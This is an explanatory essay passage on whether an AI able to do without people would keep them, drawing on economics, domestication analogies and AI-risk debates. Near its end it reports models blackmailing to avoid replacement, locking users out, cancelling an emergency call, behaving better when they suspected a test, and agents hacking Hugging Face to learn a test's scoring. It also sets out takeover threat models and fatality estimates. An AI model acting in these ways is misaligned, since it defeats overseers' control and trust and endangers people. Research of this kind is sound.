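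In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing their computers.

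Computers have since improved so much at chess that people have almost nothing to add. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that mixed chess teams now play better than a person but worse than an AI alone. That is true if the person overrules the computer, but a person who always accepts its moves plays exactly as well as it does. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, the best players now draw nearly all their games.

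The partnership between people and chess computers was worth having for perhaps 10 to 15 years after Deep Blue's victory. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which makes it easy for a computer to practise, so the period could be much longer in medicine or management.

### Knowledge, law and company

People are the only species known to have developed a technological civilisation. An AI might study them to predict how other intelligent beings behave, or to understand its own origins. This could make people valuable for a long time, but it would not require many of them. An AI would need to record a person's memories only once, whereas a farmer has to milk a cow every day. A few thousand people might be enough for experiments, and simulations might eventually replace them.

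Some people argue that an AI would keep wanting human advice because a variety of viewpoints is helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could design artificial minds that differ from each other more than people do and use less energy. Many of today's AI systems learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, but this does not settle the question, because nobody knows how varied they could become if an AI set out to make them different.

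People also have legal standing. In most countries software cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, so an AI needs a person or a company to act for it. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) lists signing documents and attending meetings among the tasks AI agents hire people for on RentAHuman. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes liability as an open question when an agent hires someone for unlawful or dangerous work.

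People could offer an AI their legal capacity to sign contracts, but an AI could replace most of this without new technology. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company under existing American law if the company's human members withdrew. Even if that were not possible, one person can sign for thousands of machines, so an AI would need few people for this. Ownership gives people a stronger position, because they own the land, mines and power plants that an AI would need. But it protects them only as long as courts and police can enforce it against the AI.

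*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that some buyers may always prefer human entertainers, athletes and companions. Chess supports this, since people still watch human champions who would lose to a chess program on a phone. But these buyers are people, so their preferences matter to an AI only if it wants to earn money from them. If the AI itself enjoyed human company, it would have a reason to keep people even without a material return.

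### How long would people stay useful?

Optimists tend to argue from what people do now, and pessimists from what an AI could eventually build. The biophysicist Gregory Stock makes the optimistic case in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from his book. He points out that people are already working hard to build power stations, data centres and chip factories, and to mine rare earth minerals. They do it cheaply and believe it is their own idea, so an AI that wanted more computing power would have no reason to interfere.

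Stock also assumes that an AI would not compete with people for the Earth. He argues that an AI would prefer space because machines work best in a cold vacuum, and that the resources people need are small compared with the energy available to it. But the machines and the factories that make them are on Earth for now. An AI would probably have a use for nearby land and energy before it could build much elsewhere.

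The extract also describes how people's usefulness could end. If an AI tired of people, it could let them serve it for another 100 years while they built robots to run factories, grow food and maintain everything else. It could then switch itself off, wait until people, who had forgotten how to live without technology, starved, and start again. Stock does not believe this will happen. But in his scenario, people's work protects them only until robots can do it, and 100 years is a short wait for an AI that expects to last for thousands of years.

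Other arguments depend on people being unlike horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* uses comparative advantage to argue that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can therefore specialise and trade with it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, thinks that society will need more than a year or two to absorb strong AI and that many jobs still require people. Both expect people to keep owning things and making the rules. Cowen's point about slow adoption applies to companies, which have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators, but it may not apply to an AI that runs its own factories.

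Yudkowsky and Soares write that "happy, healthy, free people" are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and that people would get in the way of a superintelligence building a power plant. They think hopeful writers start from a pleasant outcome and look for reasons an AI would want it, when they should start from the AI's goals and ask how it could achieve them most efficiently.

Their argument assumes that the AI can already make whatever it needs, so it has little bearing on the period before then. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* noted in late 2026 that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. The argument is also about whether people would live well. Even if an AI needed human workers, it might get more from them by keeping them in worse conditions, as egg producers do with hens.

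The two sides agree more than they seem to. Stock does not claim that people are irreplaceable, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that today's AI could manage without them. They disagree mainly about how soon robots could take over from people and whether an AI would then want what people have.

### Would people pass the tests for livestock?

Diamond devised his six tests for large mammals. Applying them to people is only an exercise, and no study supports the results, but it helps distinguish between the burdens of keeping people and the benefits.

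| Test | People | Similar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | Can live mostly on crops | Pigs |
| Growth | About 18 years to adulthood | Elephants and gorillas, up to 15 years |
| Breeding | Slow, at about 2.2 births per woman worldwide | Elephants |
| Disposition | Can organise, arm themselves and plan revolts | Grizzly bears, African buffalo |
| Panic | Usually survive capture and confinement | Cattle |
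| Social structure | Live in large groups and often accept leaders | Sheep, horses |

An adult needs about 2,000 to 2,400 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 100 watts of continuous power, or about a tenth of what a high-end AI chip uses. But people also need food energy when they aren't working, so someone who works 2,000 hours a year uses about 440 watt-hours of it for each hour of work, about as much as a humanoid robot might use in an hour.

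Keeping people takes far more energy than their food contains, because the land that grows the food could be used to generate power instead. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, including pasture. Solar panels on that area would supply roughly 30 to 60 kilowatts, hundreds of times the power a person gets from food. People now also use about 2,500 watts each for heating, transport and everything else. An AI with energy to spare might not care, but one that wanted as much energy as it could get would give up a lot by keeping people.

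Judged on growth rate alone, people are worse candidates for domestication than any of the species Diamond ruled out for growing too slowly. Feeding a child to adulthood takes up to 16,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy, and the keeper gets little work in return until the child is nearly grown. An AI can instead copy software in minutes, or use a robot that a factory can build in days.

People grow slowly, but an AI would not have to raise the first generation. More than five billion adults are already alive, and parents raise children at their own expense. Keepers of working elephants likewise caught them in the wild instead of raising them. Slow growth would matter only if the AI had to pay to raise replacements.

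The danger people pose is the more serious obstacle to keeping them as we keep animals. Captive elephants sometimes kill their keepers, but people can also plan uprisings together, hide their intentions and use weapons. Slaveholders in the Americas paid for patrols and militias because they feared revolts, and in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people overthrew the slaveholders and defeated a French army. Slavery still lasted for centuries, because crops such as sugar and cotton earned enough to cover the cost of guarding the people who grew them. A large return can outweigh the danger of keeping people, as it did with aurochs.

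Stock's imaginary AI avoids most of this trouble by deceiving its human workers. It judges that it could easily put down a revolt, but that people might first do some damage with their nuclear weapons, so it lets them think it is serving them. Paying people fairly would be another way to prevent a revolt. Keepers of animals never had to consider deceiving them in this way or paying them.

The comparison with animals also fails because people who decided that zebras were not worth keeping could simply leave them alone. An AI could not ignore people so easily if they occupied land it wanted or could switch it off. People did not leave every undomesticated species alone, either. The grizzly bear failed Diamond's test for disposition, and farmers and hunters killed so many that the number in the United States outside Alaska fell from perhaps 50,000 to fewer than 1,000 by the 1970s. People's ability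 to resist would make them harder to keep but also harder to remove, and it would protect them only while the AI could still lose a conflict with them.

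## Would trade protect people whom an AI could do without?

An AI that could win a conflict with people might still be better off trading with them. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently than the other. Under this principle, called comparative advantage, each side specialises in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Some economists think the same principle would keep people in work alongside an advanced AI, but some writers on AI doubt that it would even keep them alive.

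### Four meals an hour

Suppose that an AI can make 100 tools or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 tool or 4 meals.

| Producer | Tools per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 tool |
| Person | 1 | 4 | A quarter of a tool |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one tool for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a tool. Both gain if the person does the cooking and trades each meal for between a quarter of a tool and one tool. At half a tool per meal, the person trades 4 meals for 2 tools, twice as many as they could have made in the time they spent cooking. The AI gives 2 tools for meals that it would have had to give up 4 tools to cook itself.

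The AI gains little from this trade. The person makes 4 meals in an hour, which the AI could make in 2.4 minutes, so the trade would save it no more than that even if it gave no tools in return. In a competitive market it might gain almost nothing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one goes on producing both goods and its own costs set the price. Here the price would be one tool per meal. The person would earn 4 tools an hour, and the AI would be just as well off without them.

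These figures would be the same for a more capable AI. If it could make 10,000 tools or 10,000 meals an hour, it would still give up one tool for each meal it made, and an hour of the person's work would still save it at most 4 tools.

### Who controls the land?

The example has so far left out the land and energy needed to sustain the person. Suppose the AI could use them to make 10 tools for every hour the person works.

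| Who controls the land and energy? | Result for the person | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person, whose property is secure | Lives there and earns up to 4 tools an hour | Gains up to 3 tools an hour from trade |
| A landlord, whose property is secure | Earns at most 4 tools but faces a rent of 10 | Rents the land instead |
| Whoever can take it | Loses the land | Gains 10 tools an hour and loses at most 4 |

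In the second case nobody steals anything, but the person still cannot afford to live. Ricardo's theorem compares two parties with and without trade, and assumes that both survive and keep their property either way. It does not guarantee that a person's share of the gains will buy enough food.

In the third case, an AI that can take the land gains at least 6 tools an hour from taking it, before subtracting any losses from a fight. A more capable AI would gain even more, because it would get more out of the same land while the person's work could still save it at most 4 tools.

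### Would wages cover the cost of living?

In a widely discussed essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could still have well-paid work even though AI may one day do every job better. Computing power is limited, so its owners have to choose where to use it. In his example, the same computing power could provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor could provide $200 worth of care in the same appointment. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but using it to treat the patient would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so it makes sense for the human doctor to do it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists, who can talk to patients while computers read thousands of other scans.

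Smith argues that his case holds even if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. Competition for energy could defeat his case, since people need energy too. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith's optimism therefore requires some other limit on computing power, such as the cost of chip factories, which he says doubles every four years. In the example of tools and meals, a shortage of chips would make the land worth less than 10 tools, because an AI without spare chips has little use for more energy. The person's work would still be worth no more than 4 tools.

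Two years later, Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion. He complained that readers had mistaken a possibility for a prediction, and said the essay could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a gloomier conclusion with a standard model of production. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, supposes that an economy's output is

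*Y* = *A* × *Lᵃ* × *Kᵇ* × *Wᶜ*

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from hiring one more worker. AI systems that can do any job count as additional labour. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while the amount of land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages unless technology became twice as productive.

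Better technology has easily offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could keep doing so for many years after AI can do every job. He doesn't expect this to last, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

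In earlier societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers would remove this limit, because their wages would need to cover only their running costs. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He called these figures guesses, and they do not come from the model.

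Other economists model work as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that automation can keep raising wages as long as there are enough tasks that only people can do. In their model, wages collapse once machines can do every task, and may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Wages fall further if resources such as minerals are scarce.

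Restrepo is more hopeful. In his model, no worker earns more than the value of the computing power that would do the same work, just as the person in the example cannot earn more than 4 tools an hour. But he argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, they could set up a zone without AI and live as they had before. He acknowledges that this proof fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for other scarce resources, which is what worries Barnett. Restrepo thinks the effect would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. So he and Barnett disagree mainly about how long land and energy would stay scarce.

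Wages may also depend on whether firms run by people survive. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which AI firms become so good at coordinating large numbers of workers that they undercut every firm run by people. The human firms were small, but they had kept wages up by paying a premium for human skill. When they disappear, wages fall to whatever people could get elsewhere. The example is theoretical and uses invented numbers, and the sudden collapse happens only in a very large market.

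People could therefore keep a comparative advantage and still be very poor. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes a scenario in which people do a few leftover tasks for a fraction of today's pay.

### Sunlight and better trading partners

These economists assume that AI, or whoever owns it, pays for what it uses. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to take it without paying. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that an AI would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so many other resources.

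Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap of that size to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason for him to pay. Offering to trade with the AI would be like trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if he thought the biscuit was worth $77, he would not pay that if he could get one for less elsewhere. For trade to protect people, they would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with that light itself.

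Yudkowsky illustrates Ricardo's theorem with two countries that trade hot dogs for buns. Trade cuts one country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. The calculation counts only hours of work, not what the workers eat. He also points out that Europeans did not always get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than Native Americans' labour.

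North American history supports this fairly well. French fur traders relied on Native hunters for beaver pelts, so they had little reason to drive them away. Settlers who wanted to farm did not need the hunters, and they took the land. The comparison isn't exact, because traders and settlers also differed greatly in number, and European diseases had weakened many Native nations.

Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. If Anyone Builds It puts the same idea in terms of matter and energy, which an AI could arrange more efficiently. In the example, the AI could use the person's 10 tools' worth of land to run a machine that cooked far more than 4 meals an hour. Soares similarly argues that people keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same material into anything more useful, and that laboratory-grown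 meat might change that.

His claim holds as long as Earth's resources are worth more to the AI than the effort of taking them, however much energy there is in the rest of the Solar System. His second reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a dangerous rival, and trade would not remove that threat.

The argument requires an AI with almost unlimited ambitions, because one that wanted only a modest supply of energy would not need the last of the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies make more money from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly, so they would keep building such systems even if some turned out to be easily satisfied. This is a plausible account of the companies' incentives, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would want once it no longer worked for them.

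### What might stop an AI from taking the land?

The losses from fighting people could deter an AI from taking their land. In the example, it gains 6 tools an hour by taking the land, or 12,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth 240,000 tools today, so the AI would have to lose more than that for each person in a conflict to be deterred. At 1 per cent, the gain is worth 1.2 million tools. An AI that cared more about the distant future would use a lower rate, so it would be harder to deter.

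In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about a patient AI. Thompson imagines one that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they own. It buys the zinc if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. People would presumably tolerate small thefts, so an AI could still take a great deal through many of them.

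Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish. If there are several such AIs, each takes only part of what its people produce, because they could otherwise move to the territory of one that takes less. This requires that the AIs do not collude, as Thompson acknowledges, and that people can leave. But people can't take their land with them. A rival AI would also have to gain from taking them in, and any AI would lose by taking in someone whose work saves it 4 tools but who uses land worth 10 tools.

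Even an AI without rivals might hold back. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and *T* what it gets each year from a steady tax. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. The AI prefers the tax if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects software that can run indefinitely to be patient enough to do this. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

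This result depends on the AI's income falling after it takes everything. If the AI could put its own machines on the land and get 40 a year instead of 10, δ would have to be at least 1.17 for it to hold back, which is impossible. It would take everything however patient it was. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, meaning that the AI could mine zinc itself but would have better uses for its computing power. This is Smith's argument again, and it holds only while computing power is scarcer than land and energy.

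In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so people could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid in advance. Refusing to work is a real threat to an AI that needs the work. But land already exists, so people cannot withhold it in the same way.

### Living on property instead of wages

The people who own AI could prosper even if their wages fell to nothing. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off, partly because they would have income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Restrepo also finds that even if wages fell because land was scarce, wages and rents together would rise. In the example, someone who owned twice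 as much land as they needed could rent the spare half to the AI for up to 10 tools an hour.

For this to protect everyone, people would need to own enough property, but the poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth. Governments could tax the owners of AI and share out the money, as Restrepo suggests. The owners would also need to stay in control. Smith worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of its means of production, in which case the profits would no longer go to people.

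Laws could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society keeps for people after machines can do them. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. The Amish have similarly kept work for horses by restricting tractors, but they made that rule for themselves, and the horses had no say in it. An AI that people could no longer control would keep such a rule only if it chose to.

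Laws work only if governments are willing and able to enforce them. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. A government in that economy would get almost all its taxes from the owners of computing power and would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

### Horses had no property and no vote

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses to suggest how machines might affect workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why comparative advantage did not save the horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both gains 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre he leaves to the horse.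 If the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the daily cost of the horse's feed, he is better off selling the horse.

Cheaper feed did not protect horses either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but the number of horses kept falling. One likely reason is that horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors did not make cheaper.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are in a better position than horses were. He thinks that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task, which leaves room to specialise. This oversimplifies the case of horses, since early tractors could plough but not weed. His other points are stronger. Unlike horses, people can use new technology to produce more. They also own the AI and can spend the profits on things that other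 people make. Tabarrok accepts that the argument could fail if robots became as capable as people without making society much richer.

Horses also had no way to defend their interests, since they could not own property, bargain or vote. People can do all three, but they would probably lose their bargaining power first, because it depends on having work to withhold and would shrink as robots took over that work. Property rights and votes could last longer, because people staff the courts, police and armies that uphold them and could refuse an order to turn on their neighbours. If machines replaced those people, that safeguard would disappear too.

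The Cherokee, a Native American nation in the south-eastern United States, had some of these advantages. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they traded with their white neighbours. Georgia wanted their land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee and forced about 16,000 of them to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died. Unlike most adults in democracies today, the Cherokee could not vote in their country's elections. A vote might have won them a more sympathetic government, but that government would also have had to be strong enough to keep the settlers out.

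## Might an AI keep people for reasons other than use?

An AI that needed nothing from people might still keep them because it liked them. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Minsky added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

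Minsky may not have meant the remark as a serious forecast. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) reports that a former associate advised against using any of Minsky's outrageous remarks unless he had said it three times. Minsky also complained that Darrach had misquoted him on how soon such machines would arrive.

The remark assumes that the keeper cares about the animal. A pet gives no material return, so it depends on its owner's affection. Even a fond owner decides how many pets to have and whether they may breed, and most American owners have their dogs and cats neutered. An AI that kept people as pets might therefore want far fewer than eight billion of them.

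### How little concern would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, thinks that an AI might spare people even if it cared about them very little, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. He was replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), which explains why an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. Christiano thought that total indifference was unlikely.

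In his view, an AI would mainly lose time by keeping Earth livable. Building factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, and avoiding that might slow it down by about a month. For an AI that expected to use the resources of many other stars, he put the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. Yudkowsky put the loss from leaving Earth its sunlight at about half a billionth, so the two sides roughly agree on how much the AI would give up.

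A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and a billionth is about $100,000. People spend far more than that on things that are no use to them. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that most people doubt exist. Americans spend more than a thousandth of the world's income on pets.

An AI will spare people if the share of its resources that it would willingly spend on them is greater than the share needed to spare them. Christiano thinks that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI could be a thousand times less kind than people and still spare them. The same comparison explains why human kindness has failed to save many wild species, because a farmer who leaves a forest standing gives up much more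 than a millionth of what he owns.

Christiano does not think that *c* would always be tiny. Two AIs at war might each need every resource quickly, and killing people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that an AI takeover would kill billions. Soares feared that survivors might build a rival AI, but another commenter on his post replied that guarding each person with several AIs would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

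Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, put rough numbers on the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If AIs whose aims went badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he puts the chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent. He thinks a slight motive would fail about a fifth of the time, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. This leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough.

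| What kills people after a takeover | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% |
| Any of these | About 25% |

Greenblatt lowers the remaining 30 per cent to about 25 because some AIs might care a great deal about people or not want to expand quickly. The 25 per cent is his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people, and the 15 per cent in the table is the chance that it would kill everyone. Counting deaths from every cause, he expects about half of all people to die on average.

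These estimates depend heavily on Greenblatt's guess about how likely an AI is to care even a little about people. A commenter on the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, Greenblatt's method gives about a one in ten chance that slight concern would save people, instead of seven in ten. Nobody has evidence that could settle which guess is better.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might also give them only a poor sort of survival. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Keeping them as digital copies of their brains might take only a trillionth of its resources. He counts copying people without their consent as killing them, but an AI might not. Many of the species that survive only in zoos live much as people would in such a shelter, with a few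 hundred animals in a handful of enclosures.

The slight motive to keep people alive that Greenblatt describes also includes the hope that an alien civilisation might one day pay the AI for doing so. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human minds to sell to aliens. In that case people would again survive because they were useful, although the AI would be keeping them for a buyer rather than for its own use.

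### Better horses

Christiano gives several reasons why an AI might care about people at all. People are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they care a little about weaker creatures. An AI with many separate preferences would have many chances to acquire a kind one. Companies also train AI on the writing of people who are mostly kind, and reward it for treating users well. He concedes that AI would lose its kindness if its training went on long enough and included many cases where kindness was a handicap.

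Soares agrees that an AI might well care a little about something resembling people, but he doubts it would care about actual people. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with horses. After tractors replaced horses, people kept some because they liked them. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, they would have kept even fewer real ones. An AI that enjoyed human company might similarly build companions it enjoyed more.

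People's own tastes offer some support. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweet, ripe fruit, and once people knew how, they made ice cream. People can also grow fond of machines. Sony began selling a robot dog in 1999, and some Japanese owners have held temple funerals for theirs. The robots have not replaced live dogs, but they are still poor imitations.

A rider who loves a particular horse would not exchange it for a better one. An AI that had become attached to the people it knew might likewise keep them, however good its artificial companions were. But this attachment might protect people who are already alive without giving the AI a reason to want more of them, much as farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor but did not want new ones.

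An AI might also keep people but alter them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that even people who want to conserve nature might remove its parasites and deadly mosquitoes if they could. Dog breeders have similarly altered animals they love, giving pugs flat, babyish faces that appeal to buyers but make it hard for many of the dogs to breathe.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could try to give people what they want and still do great harm. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that "caring about people" covers many different aims, few of which lead to a future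 people would choose.

Christiano replied that this misdescribes how kindness works. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. An AI could also ask, because people can say what they want. This answers the cruder examples well, but Soares's better examples involve people who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start.

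Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where they were arguing, suggested that an AI that thought hard about kindness might see no reason to favour beings already alive over better ones it could create. Christiano thought that most people would not reason this way however long they reflected, but this does not show that an AI would not.

The argument made Soares a little more willing to believe that an AI with the wrong aims would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He had also said that he might not put his confidence in the worse outcome above 90 per cent. So the dispute is partly about which lives would count as survival.

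In Yudkowsky's comparison, the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give a stranger $77. But in 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, more than two million times as much. Christiano is right that the very rich give away far more than a billionth of what they have. However, they choose what to spend it on, so a stranger cannot count on getting any of it.

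### Do present models care about people?

Today's AI models usually sound as if they care, because their developers train them to. In the guidelines it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants the model to care about the people it talks to and about humanity as a whole. Tests have given mixed results.

Digi24's *„Nașul AI” a dezvăluit singura soluție pentru ca omenirea să poată supraviețui*, a Romanian news report, describes a simulation that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model read invented emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left it little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement. In other simulations, the user was breaking the law, and the model locked the user out of computer systems and alerted the press and the police. It may have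 been acting out of concern for the victims, but it was not doing what the user wanted.

Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. Some blackmailed in more than 90 per cent of runs. In an even more contrived scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency call that would have saved a trapped executive's life. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of runs where it said the situation was a test.

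That gap makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved much better than earlier models, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, its behaviour got somewhat worse in some cases.

Incidents outside the laboratory suggest indifference more than malice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported the following month that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* summarises an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, cited the incident. He said that present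 systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being.

None of this is strong evidence about how an AI that could do without people would treat them. That includes the bad behaviour, much of which came from artificial situations. Present models depend on companies that can retrain them or switch them off, so they have little to lose by being kind. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a model that is nice 95 per cent of the time need not be "95 per cent nice", because it may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it has more options. A model can also describe how a caring person would act without caring itself. Training may still produce real concern, but today's tests cannot show whether that concern would last if no one could retrain the model or switch it off.

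### Mothers and babies

Hinton has proposed giving AI a lasting concern for people. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his reasoning that a mother and her baby are the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton also argued that an AI with this instinct would not want to remove it, even if it could rewrite itself, because it would not want people to die.

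Hinton has since repeated the idea several times. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said in Toronto in 2026 that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect people from dangerous ones. He called the proposal the best he could do so far. Entrepreneur reports that he did not know how to build an instinct to care this way. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) says that nobody has a reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

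Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, supported part of the idea. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he pointed out that people's evolved parental instincts extend to the helpless young of other species, even species we might eat. He thinks engineers could build similar drives into AI.

This spillover supports Hinton's view because it means that care can extend well beyond a parent's own child. It also supports Soares's view, since ants evolved to care for their larvae but also care for beetles that eat those larvae. An AI with a parental instinct might similarly find something that triggers the instinct more strongly than people do. Hinton argues that a caring AI would protect its own instinct, but it would protect a faulty instinct just as firmly.

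A baby's control over its mother also depends on a long shared evolutionary history. Babies evolved to cry in ways that parents find hard to ignore, and mothers who responded left more descendants. People and AI have no such history, so engineers would have to build a mother's responsiveness into the AI directly, and they could not safely test it on an AI that people were unable to stop.

### The pets of kind owners

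Even if Hinton's proposal worked, the philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to the result. Starting from Minsky's remark, he argues that a humanity kept as pets by a kind AI would not be free. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom requires more than being left alone. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests, so a slave is dominated even if the master never gives an order.

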